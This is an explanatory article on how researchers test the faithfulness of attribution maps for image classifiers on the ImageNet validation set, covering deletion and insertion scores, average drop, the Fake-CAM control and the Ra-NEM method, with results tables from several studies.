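# Testing the faithfulness of attribution maps on ImageNet validation images

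## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the ImageNet validation set

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, that rates how important each part was to one output of an image classifier. Researchers usually lay it over the photograph as a heat map to show which parts supposedly led a neural network to label the picture "goldfish". There are dozens of procedures for producing these maps, called attribution methods, and they often give different maps for the same photograph and output. Anyone relying on a map therefore has to ask whether it is faithful, meaning that its scores match what the classifier actually used.

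Researchers usually test the faithfulness of attribution maps on photographs from the validation set of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a large public collection of labelled pictures. They run several attribution methods on the photographs, remove or restore the pixels that each map ranks highest, and compare how the classifier's output changes. They disagree about how far this test measures faithfulness.

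### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class. For a typical ImageNet network, that means 150,528 inputs (a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels) and 1,000 outputs. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_c is the logit for class c. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

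An attribution map is always for one target class. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an image and a target class and returns one score for each pixel position. The target is usually the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct, and a different target gives a different map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes an example in which ResNet50, a widely used network, also detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

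The target can be a class's logit or its probability, and the two are not interchangeable. Softmax normalizes across all classes, so lowering the logit for "cow" raises the probability of "sheep" even if the logit for "sheep" doesn't change. A pixel can therefore affect the probability of a class without affecting its logit.

### How attribution methods work

The simplest method computes the gradient of the target output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in that pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network. But the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. When a classifier is close to certain, its output can be almost flat around the image, which makes the gradient small even for pixels that the prediction depends on.

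Integrated Gradients was designed to address this problem. It starts from a reference image, often plain black, and moves in small steps towards the photograph, averaging each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the reference image.

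Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across the image. This layer outputs a stack of grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, then adds the grids up. In ResNet50 the grids are only 7 by 7, so the maps look like smooth blobs when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

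Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time until all of it has reached the pixels. At each layer, a fixed rule divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that, under certain conditions, one version of the method gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

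RISE needs no access to the inside of the network at all. Petsiuk and colleagues take a 7 by 7 grid, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the photograph by this mask dims the hidden parts to black. The classifier runs on the masked photograph, and the probability it gives to the target class becomes the weight of that mask. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

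S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σ_i p_i · M_i(λ)

where M_i(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel, p_i is the probability under mask i, and E[M] corrects for how often a pixel is visible. In effect, a pixel's score is the average probability of the class when that pixel is showing. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They had two reasons for the coarse grid: masking pixels independently can swing the output by accident, and it would leave 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks to sample from.

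All those runs take time. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured an average of 12.8 seconds for RISE and 0.008 seconds for plain gradients on the same graphics card. Their method, like that of Schinagl and colleagues, avoids the repeated runs by training a second network to produce the map in a single pass.

Textbook groupings of these methods (gradient, propagation, perturbation) are only a rough guide. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe such categories as loose collections whose members seldom share a precise mechanism. They identify 26 methods, for images and other data, that all simulate removing part of the input. Gradients are closely related, since they describe the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input.

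### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely a map's scores match what the classifier used. Many papers call it fidelity. It is different from plausibility, which *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) defines as how visually convincing an explanation is to a human.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. Suppose that cars in the training photographs nearly always stood on roads, and that the classifier learned to give "car" a high probability whenever there is asphalt in the picture. A faithful map would then mark the road, although most people would find an unfaithful map that marks the car more convincing. Grading maps by their overlap with a box that a person drew around the car would give the faithful map a low score.

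In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. For completeness, Petsiuk and colleagues ran this test on their own method, but they warned that a good result may not reflect the causal processes in the network.

Networks that resist noise tend to yield maps that look more plausible, but Nielsen and colleagues did not find those maps more faithful in general. This is limited evidence that plausibility and faithfulness differ in practice, because the study used a faithfulness score of its own design and small networks from 2023 that classified tiny photographs and medical images. Still, the distinction is easy to overlook. Schinagl and colleagues list close alignment with object boundaries among the merits of their maps, beside the faithfulness scores. Such alignment makes a map more plausible, but on its own it is not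 evidence about what the classifier used.

### The 2012 ImageNet data

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged by the concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and orders them from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. The annual challenge of that name began in 2010 and used a fixed subset. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, none of which contains another. That year the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, so a classifier has to tell very similar breeds apart.

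| Split | Images | Images per class | Class labels | Images with object boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public | 523,966 |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public | 50,000 |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | hidden | 100,000 |

The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked that each one showed its class. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows other objects. The challenge therefore let an algorithm name five classes per image, so that it would not lose marks for naming an object that was present but unlabelled.

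The boxes are part of a companion task in which algorithms had to locate the object as well as name it. Each box is the smallest rectangle that contains all the visible parts of one instance of the labelled class. The validation images have 64,058 boxes, and about 40% of the training images have boxes too. Because the boxes show where the object is, they can be used in a test of plausibility such as the pointing game.

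The validation set became the usual test bed for several practical reasons, one of which is that its labels are public. The ImageNet organisers released the validation photographs with their labels in June 2012 and the test photographs without labels a month later. Researchers do not need the labels to explain the class a classifier predicts, but they do need them to track its accuracy or, as Schinagl and colleagues do, to also explain the correct class for images it got wrong.

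Ready-made classifiers are probably the bigger attraction. Training a network on 1.28 million photographs takes a lot of computation, and software libraries offer networks that are already trained. Petsiuk and colleagues downloaded ResNet50 and VGG16 in 2018. Møller and colleagues took four networks from a library in 2026, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of square patches. Different research groups can then compare their attribution methods on the same classifiers.

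Those classifiers were also not trained on the validation photographs, and the organisers undertook to remove any duplicates between the training data and the rest. This matters because a network may have partly memorised its training photographs, so the features that lead to a confident output on them could differ from those that do so on a new photograph. The separation is imperfect, since developers have long used validation accuracy to choose between network designs.

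Researchers use very different amounts of the set. Schinagl and colleagues evaluated on all 50,000 images with two vision transformers. Møller and colleagues sampled 1,000 images for evaluation and used up to 10,000 others from the same set to train their explanation network. The more basic objections to the set, which include label errors and the way the photographs frame their objects, apply however many images researchers use and however convenient the data is.

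### Why every score is indirect

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a natural photograph. Labels and bounding boxes name and locate objects, but they do not record what the classifier used. The network's weights do not solve the problem either, because the network combines pixels in non-linear ways that are hard to divide into shares. For example, a classifier might give "car" a high probability if it detects either of two wheels. Covering one wheel then changes nothing, but the probability drops sharply when both are covered. One could defend crediting each wheel with half the effect, or with none of it because neither wheel was needed when the other was visible.

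Some researchers have tried to settle such questions with axioms, general conditions that any good attribution method should meet. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a useless map, one that assigns the same score to every pixel, meets several of the proposed axioms, including continuity and the requirement that the scores add up properly. They conclude that faithfulness has to be estimated by experiment, with a particular method, classifier and dataset.

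The experiment nearly always involves altering the image. Covert and colleagues trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if an effect disappears when one factor is removed, that factor was part of its cause. The deletion and insertion scores, the most common measures, apply this to a whole map by tracking the class probability as pixels are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them. Schinagl and colleagues train their network to do well on these scores, but still describe them as "proxy measures of explanation quality".

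Psychologists look for reliability and validity in a test, and it helps to consider the two separately when judging a proxy. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A valid measure must be reliable, but a reliable one may be invalid. For example, a score that only rewarded maps for being bright in the middle might be highly reliable, ranking attribution methods in the same order on every photograph, without measuring faithfulness at all.

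Researchers can check reliability on ordinary photographs, for instance by testing whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Validity is much harder to check because, as Tomsett and colleagues observe, a true check would require the correct maps, which are what attribution methods try to estimate. They experimented with artificial images generated by rules, for which they could work out the correct map, but only with very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

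Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some consider the scores usable. Møller and colleagues argue that publishing a single map commits a researcher to an order of importance among the pixels, and that the deletion and insertion curves test that order. Others want to fix the test first, because a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the classifier's training data and because the choice of what replaces the removed pixels can change which of the two leading methods scores higher, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports for breast MRI scans. A more sceptical group holds that no fix will be enough for natural photographs, and that only images or classifiers built to have a known right answer can show whether a score is valid.

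## How attribution methods are compared on two classifiers

Researchers disagree about what the removal test is worth, but they largely agree on how to run it. A typical comparison goes as follows:

1. Researchers choose photographs from the ImageNet validation set and two trained classifiers, such as ResNet50 and a vision transformer.
2. For each photograph and classifier, they choose a class to explain.
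3. They run every attribution method in the comparison, which gives one map per method, photograph and classifier.
4. They sort the pixels of each map from the highest score to the lowest.
5. They remove pixels from the photograph in that order, a fixed number at a time, by overwriting them with a fill value such as black. After each step they run the classifier and record the probability of the chosen class. For the insertion score, they start with a blank or blurred canvas and restore the pixels instead.
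6. They plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, and measure the area under the curve.
7. They average the areas over all the photographs, so that each method has one score per classifier.
8. They rank the methods by score, separately for each classifier.

Comparing eight methods on 1,000 photographs and two classifiers requires 16,000 maps. If each deletion curve has 100 steps, the deletion score alone requires 1.6 million classifier runs. This amount of computation is one reason many researchers use a sample of the validation set or remove pixels in large batches.

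The choice of class matters most when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a network sees a photograph of a beagle and gives "basset" a probability of 0.9 and "beagle" 0.01. If researchers explain the predicted class, the deletion curve starts at 0.9, which leaves plenty of room for good and bad maps to score differently. If they explain the labelled class, the curve starts at 0.01, and almost any map will get an excellent deletion score. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) describes both versions and reports results for each. Researchers can also keep only the photographs that the classifier gets right, but each classifier then has its own set of photographs.

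Researchers rank the methods separately for each classifier because the raw scores depend on the classifier as well as on the map. A very confident network's deletion curves start near 1, and some networks keep predicting the same class longer than others as pixels are removed. Researchers use the second classifier to check that a ranking is not specific to one network.

### The deletion and insertion scores

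Suppose that it takes n steps to remove every pixel. Let p_0 be the probability of the chosen class for the original photograph, and p_k the probability after k steps. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines, gives

deletion score = (1/n) · Σ_{k=1}^{n} (p_{k−1} + p_k) / 2

For the insertion score, let q_0 be the probability for the empty or blurred canvas, and q_k the probability after restoring k batches of pixels, most important first:

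insertion score = (1/n) · Σ_{k=1}^{n} (q_{k−1} + q_k) / 2

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A low deletion score means the probability collapsed early, and a high insertion score means it recovered early.

For example, suppose a photograph of a goldfish is divided into four equal regions, which are removed one at a time in the order a map ranks them. The classifier initially gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9. One map ranks the region with the fish's head first, and the probabilities run 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0. The areas of the four strips under this curve are 0.15, 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.0125, so the deletion score is 0.2625. Another map ranks a patch of water first, and the probabilities run 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, for a deletion score of 0.4625. The first map does better because a lower score is better. Both curves begin and end at the same height, so the scores differ only because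 the probability falls earlier with the first map.

The calculation uses only the order of the regions. A map that gives them scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00 (with the tie broken the right way) gets the same result as one that gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, even though the two maps assign very different importance to the head. DEEL, the group behind the attribution software library Xplique, notes this limit in its documentation.

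Averaging over photographs gives more weight to those the classifier is sure about, unless researchers first divide each curve by its starting value. If the classifier had started at 0.45 and every later probability had been half as large, the two maps would have scored about 0.13 and 0.23. The gap between them would have been half as wide, although the removals had the same proportional effect.

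Deletion and insertion can give the same map different results, because deletion measures how quickly the classifier loses its evidence and insertion measures how little evidence it needs. For example, the car classifier needs only one of two wheels. If a map ranks one wheel first and the other last, its insertion score is high because restoring the first wheel is enough, but its deletion score is poor because the probability stays high until deletion reaches the second wheel.

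### The earlier pixel-flipping measure

The removal test is older than these two scores. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended a procedure for black-and-white images, in which researchers flipped one pixel at a time and watched the classifier's output. That is why the approach is often called pixel flipping. Their version for colour photographs overwrites small squares, starting with the most relevant, and measures the area over the curve instead of the area under it:

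AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( f(x_0) − f(x_k) ) ⟩

Here x_0 is the original photograph, x_k is the image after k squares, f is the classifier's score for the class, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over all photographs. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. In the goldfish example, the map that starts with the head gets (0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.60, and the map that starts with the water gets 0.44. The maps rank in the same order as under the deletion score because, for a single photograph, the AOPC is the starting value minus the average height of the curve.

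Samek and colleagues, by contrast, stopped early. They used squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and overwrote only the first 100, or 15.7% of the image. They argued that the order of the irrelevant regions does not matter. In the goldfish example, stopping after two regions would give 0.43 and 0.17, a wider gap than with the full curve.

They filled each square with colours drawn uniformly at random and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They reasoned that a region is relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they did not want to depend on one special kind of removal. They used a single classifier and explained its predicted class for each of the first 5,040 images in the 2012 ImageNet data. Running two settings on these images took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

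Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods with a random ordering of the squares, a useful control because it shows how far the score would fall if someone overwrote squares without consulting a map. Layer-wise relevance propagation did better than deconvolution (an older method that runs the network's layers in reverse) and plain gradients. This is one early result from a 2015 network, and one of the co-authors, Sebastian Bach, had also led the work that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. Since then, papers have commonly introduced a method and reported that it performs best.

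### The 2018 RISE experiment

The deletion and insertion scores in their current form come from the paper that introduced RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the test on ResNet50 and VGG16 and explained the class that each network rated most probable. They used the ImageNet validation split but did not say how many of its 50,000 images they tested.

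The RISE paper compares RISE with Grad-CAM, a sliding window method and LIME. Of the four, only Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. The sliding window method covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time, moving it by 8 pixels, and records how the classifier's output changes. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, switches off random combinations of patches, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. In this comparison, it used 1,000 combinations per photograph.

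For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set the removed pixels to a constant value, which is zero in their published algorithm. They considered blurring the pixels instead, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse detail that survives the blur. The probability would then hardly fall, even if the blurred region was important.

For insertion, they instead started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. A constant canvas gives the restored region a sharp outline, which can itself influence the classifier. In their example, a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids such hard edges, and they also report that it gave higher scores for all the methods.

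Their results were as follows, with standard deviations over three runs for RISE:

| Classifier and score | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, deletion (lower is better) | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| ResNet50, insertion (higher is better) | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
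| VGG16, insertion | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

The four methods finish in the same order in every row, which probably helped make the design popular. But some of the gaps are tiny. LIME beats Grad-CAM by 0.0015 on ResNet50 deletion and by 0.0018 on VGG16 insertion. The standard deviations measure only how much RISE varies with its random masks, not how much the averages would change with another sample of photographs, so they don't help to judge these gaps.

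RISE also had something of an advantage on the deletion score, because it builds its maps in much the same way as the score tests them, by setting parts of the photograph to zero and recording the class probability. This doesn't make the result wrong, since a method that measures the effect of removal would be expected to predict it well, but the win is weaker evidence than it would be on a test that had less in common with the method. The table has no random ordering either, so it does not show how much better than chance the worst method was.

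Insertion scores are better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but all four deletion scores are worse. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet50, which they thought natural because it is the better classifier, but this holds only for insertion. The deletion scores are probably worse because the stronger network recognises the object from fewer remaining pixels, which raises both the insertion and deletion curves. If so, the difference between the classifiers does not reflect the quality of the maps.

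### Average drop and increase in confidence

Two other scores use a single altered image to test each map, instead of gradual removal. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) proposed them along with a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients at each location differently. Computing the scores involves multiplying the photograph by the map, so that highly scored pixels stay bright and the rest fade towards black, and then running the classifier on the result.

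Let Y_i be the probability of the class for photograph i, and O_i the probability for the faded version. Over N photographs,

average drop = (100/N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

increase in confidence = (100/N) · (number of photographs with O_i > Y_i)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. A lower average drop is better, since a good map should keep the parts of the photograph the classifier relies on. The formula counts a rise in probability as a drop of zero. Increase in confidence is the percentage of photographs with such a rise, which can happen when the map hides a distracting background, and a higher percentage is better.

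Chattopadhay and colleagues used a VGG16 network on the validation set and found an average drop in confidence of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. Confidence increased on 17.1% of the photographs with Grad-CAM++ and on 13.4% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ had the smaller drop on 70.7% of the photographs.

These scores depend on the values in the map as well as their order, whereas deletion and insertion depend only on the order. A map that is bright everywhere can easily score well, because it leaves the photograph almost unchanged. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) builds such a map, called "Fake-CAM", whose value is 1 everywhere except the top left corner, where it is 0. Fake-CAM is the same for every photograph and class, so it contains no information about the classifier.

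Fake-CAM, which produces a blank map, was tested on all 50,000 validation images with six convolutional networks. Its average drop was 0.15% on VGG16 and 0.38% on ResNet50, compared with 26.1% and 8.6% for Score-CAM, the best real method. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks, so anyone choosing a method by that metric alone would have picked it over the real ones. On four of the networks, it also had the highest increase in confidence.

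Deletion was much more reliable than insertion at detecting the fake map. On ResNet50, Fake-CAM had a deletion score of 0.381, while the real methods scored between 0.133 and 0.175. Insertion also ranked Fake-CAM last on ResNet50, but on VGG16 its insertion score was 0.357, well above the 0.196 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method. Nearly all the pixels in the fake map have the same value, so the software restores them in an order unrelated to the classifier.

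Poppi and colleagues proposed combining average drop with the map's overall brightness and with how much the map changes when the attribution method runs again on the faded photograph. Fake-CAM scores close to zero on the combined metric because its map is bright everywhere. However, the brightness penalty favors small maps, and a faithful map has to be large if the classifier uses most of the image.

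Score-CAM had the lowest average drop of the real methods on every network, but this result also deserves some caution. Score-CAM weights each grid of the convolutional layer by how much the class score rises when the grid masks the photograph, which is close to what average drop measures.

### A comparison from June 2026

The basic design has changed little since 2018, although newer studies tend to pair a convolutional network with a vision transformer. For example, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) tests eight attribution methods on ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using a sample of 1,000 validation images, one per class.

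The paper's own method, Reveal-IG, is a variant of Integrated Gradients. At each point on the path, it averages the classifier's response over several random images instead of using just one image. The images start as pure noise and gradually approach the photograph. Reveal-IG assigns each pixel its share of the change in the average response. It takes about 1.1 seconds per map on ResNet50, compared with 0.17 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

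Murphy and Shrestha's tests differ from those of Petsiuk and colleagues in several ways. They explain the labelled class if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.05, and the predicted class otherwise, which avoids curves that start near zero. They track the logit of the class instead of its probability. They also use the same blurred image for both tests, replacing original pixels with blurred ones in deletion and restoring the original pixels in insertion. They describe this as following the RISE protocol, but RISE's deletion test used a constant fill.

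Their main score for each method is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They calculate it in two ways because all eight methods give negative scores to some pixels, which means those pixels count against the class. In one version they ignore the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. In the other they set negative scores to zero and rank only the pixels that count for the class.

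| Method | How it works | ResNet50, sign ignored | ResNet50, support only | ViT-B/16, sign ignored | ViT-B/16, support only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal-IG | averages over noisy images that close in on the photograph | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |
| Blur-IG | moves from a blurred photograph to a sharp one | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | emphasises the part of the path where the logit changes fastest | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
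| SmoothGrad | averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | bends the path to avoid steep gradients | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Expected Gradients | uses training photographs as references | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | starts from a constant reference | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Plain gradients | one backward pass | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |

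How the sign of an attribution is treated has a large effect on the ranking. On ResNet50, Blur-IG comes first when the sign is ignored and fifth when only pixels that support the class are counted. DEEL advises against taking absolute values before running these tests. Removing a pixel that counts against a class should raise the probability of that class, so there is no reason to remove it early in a deletion test.

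Murphy and Shrestha give 95% confidence intervals, which makes their table easier to read than the one from 2018. With the sign ignored, the intervals for Blur-IG and Reveal-IG are about ±0.008 on ResNet50 and about ±0.014 on the transformer. The two methods' intervals overlap on both classifiers, so it is unclear which ranks first. In this version of the test, three pairs of methods with adjacent ranks swap places between the classifiers, including the top two.

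Reveal-IG's lead on supporting pixels is much too large to be due to sampling chance. However, Murphy and Shrestha appear to have tuned the method on the test photographs. They tried several values for the amount of noise at the end of the path, and the figures for the best one are identical to those in the main results. The tuning probably made little difference to the outcome, since even the worst setting scored 0.124 on ResNet50, ahead of the closest competitor's 0.104.

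They also ran a test called Sensitivity-n, which uses the values of the map and not just their order. It removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the total score of each set predicts the change in the logit. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation on both classifiers, at 0.08, and no other method got above 0.04. Even 0.08 is barely better than no correlation, so a method can lead the insertion and deletion tests by a wide margin while its scores poorly predict the effect of removing an arbitrary set of pixels.

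In a separate experiment on tabular data, Murphy and Shrestha found that methods that work by replacing inputs did well on replacement tests, and they acknowledge that such tests favour those methods. Their image tests may similarly favour Blur-IG, because the blurred canvas has the same blur setting as that method's starting point.

### Choices that vary between papers

Papers also differ in the order in which they remove parts of the image. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, divide each photograph into the 196 square patches that a vision transformer uses and set them to zero one at a time, once starting with the most relevant patches and once starting with the least relevant. They then subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

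This measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score under another name. Removing the least relevant patches first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, provided that both tests use the same fill value. For example, removing the lowest-ranked 60% of the patches leaves the top 40% on a blank canvas, the same image that insertion produces after restoring the top 40%. The images differ in the RISE experiment, which used a constant for one test and a blur for the other.

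Subtracting one area from the other can hide which area accounts for a method's higher score. On ImageNet, Su and Luo report a difference of 0.382 for their own method, BiCAM, and 0.369 for an older one, AG-CAM. But AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the most relevant patches, with an area of 0.161 compared with 0.165. BiCAM scored higher overall because it was better at identifying the patches the classifier didn't need.

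The table sets out the main choices in six of the studies.

| Study | Images | Class explained | Removed per step | Fill value | Output tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | first 5,040 | predicted | one 9 by 9 square, for 100 steps | random colours | class score |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | validation split, number not stated | predicted | fixed number of pixels, not stated | zero for deletion, blur for insertion | probability |
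| Poppi and colleagues | all 50,000 | not stated | not stated | not stated | probability |
| Barkan and colleagues | validation set | predicted and labelled, separately | 10% of pixels | zero | probability |
| Murphy and Shrestha | 1,000, one per class | labelled if its probability is above 0.05, otherwise predicted | not stated | blur for both | logit |
| Su and Luo | not stated | not stated | one of 196 patches | zero | accuracy, in the plotted curves |

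The entry "zero" is ambiguous because software usually subtracts the average colour of the training photographs before an image enters the network. Zero means black if researchers apply it before that step and dull grey if they apply it afterwards. DEEL warns that the step count and the maximum share of pixels removed "may drastically change the score", and suggests more steps for inputs with many features. With steps of 10%, a map gets no credit for ranking the most important 1% of pixels above the next 9%.

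When a study compares two classifiers, filtering photographs by each classifier's predictions can leave a different set for each. Murphy and Shrestha did not filter for insertion and deletion, but they did for a separate measure of how much of each map falls on the labelled object. For that measure, they kept only photographs in which the object was large enough and the classifier gave the labelled class a probability above 0.05. This left 879 photographs for ResNet50 and 914 for the more accurate transformer, so any difference between the two sets of results could come partly from the photographs.

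Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the method, network and dataset have the same names. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, Petsiuk and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.615 and Poppi and colleagues report 0.196, although their deletion scores are nearly equal (0.109 and 0.111). The canvas may explain the gap, since Petsiuk and colleagues found that a blurred one raised all insertion scores. Average drop also varies between papers. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, Chattopadhay and colleagues report 46.6% and Poppi and colleagues 66.4%. Both found that Grad-CAM++ did better, by about 10 percentage points in the earlier paper and 34 in the later one.

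## The case that the scores are usable measures of faithfulness

Researchers who consider the deletion and insertion scores usable point out that removing pixels is an experiment, so it gives direct evidence that certain pixels affect the output. Petsiuk and colleagues called the scores causal metrics for this reason.

The insertion test doesn't require anyone to judge which parts of a photograph should matter, so it is cheaper than human annotation and its score doesn't depend on how plausible the map looks to people. Petsiuk and colleagues prefer insertion for these reasons, as does *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021).

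The test needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on both convolutional networks and transformers. It also tests every attribution method with the same steps on the same images. These advantages help explain why the scores remain in use. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), for example, reports both scores for its ordered maps.

Testing every method the same way doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some methods resemble the test more than others do. The causal argument also has a gap. The experiment shows which pixels affect the output on altered photographs, but supporters assume that the same pixels explain the output on the original.

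### The monotonicity argument

Møller and colleagues argue that testing only the order of the pixels is justified because a single map already commits a researcher to an order. Their argument depends on an assumption called monotonicity.

Let T_n be the set of n pixels that best preserves the classifier's output when everything else is hidden. Monotonicity means that

T_n ⊂ T_{n+1} for every n

If the best n pixels are always among the best n+1, then starting with the best pixel and adding one at a time gives an ideal order. That order reaches the highest possible point at every step of the insertion curve, so it also has the largest possible area under the curve. Maximising the insertion score then finds the best set of every size.

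Monotonicity holds if each pixel adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others, as LIME and several other attribution methods assume. It can fail when parts of a photograph work in combination. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has three regions, and the classifier responds as follows:

| Visible regions | Probability of "bicycle" |
|---|---|
| Frame only | 0.40 |
| One wheel only | 0.10 |
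| Frame and one wheel | 0.50 |
| Both wheels | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.95 |

The best single region is the frame, but the best pair is the two wheels. The average probability after one, two and three regions is 0.62 for an order that starts with the frame and 0.65 for one that starts with the wheels. No order can reach 0.75, the average for the best set of each size.

Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They argue that training for the score still makes sense because it favours maps whose top pixels preserve the model's output at many set sizes. They add that a researcher who rejects monotonicity should publish a separate map for each set size.

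This is a reasonable defence of testing the order, but it doesn't show that the best-scoring order is the most faithful. A method might rank the bicycle's regions by how well the classifier recognises the bicycle from each one alone. It would correctly put the frame first but score lower than a method that put the wheels first.

### Ra-NEM

If the scores do measure faithfulness, it makes sense to design attribution methods that maximise them. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, short for Ranking Neural Explanation Mask. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the masking network, which reads the classifier's internal representations of a photograph and produces a map. Training works as follows:

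1. The masking network produces a map for a training photograph.
2. The software picks a random number k between 1 and 50,176, the number of pixels in the photograph.
3. It keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise.
4. The classifier runs on the result, and the software adjusts the masking network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

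The insertion score is the average of this probability over all values of k, so random values of k give an unbiased estimate without the need to compute the whole curve. Møller and colleagues used six values per photograph, which gives only a rough estimate for any one photograph, but the errors tend to cancel out over many training steps. On ResNet50, training with one value instead of six lowered the final score from 0.607 to 0.520.

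Step 3 selects the top k pixels, and a slight change in a pixel's score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so there is no gradient to train on. Møller and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel top-k trick, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each pixel's score and selects the k pixels with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, with the chance of drawing each remaining pixel i proportional to exp(a_i), where a_i is its score. A pixel's chance of selection therefore rises gradually with its score.

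The classifier still receives a photograph in which each pixel is either original or replaced. The software treats the cutoff as a smooth curve only when computing the gradient. An older technique selects one pixel per repetition, which would be far too slow when k is in the tens of thousands.

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on ResNet50, VGG16, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer, using 1,000 validation images that Ra-NEM had not been trained on. They scored faithfulness as the insertion score, computed with a blurred canvas, minus the deletion score, computed with removed pixels set to zero.

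| Method | How it works | ResNet50 | Average over classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | trained to rank pixels | 0.607 | 0.494 |
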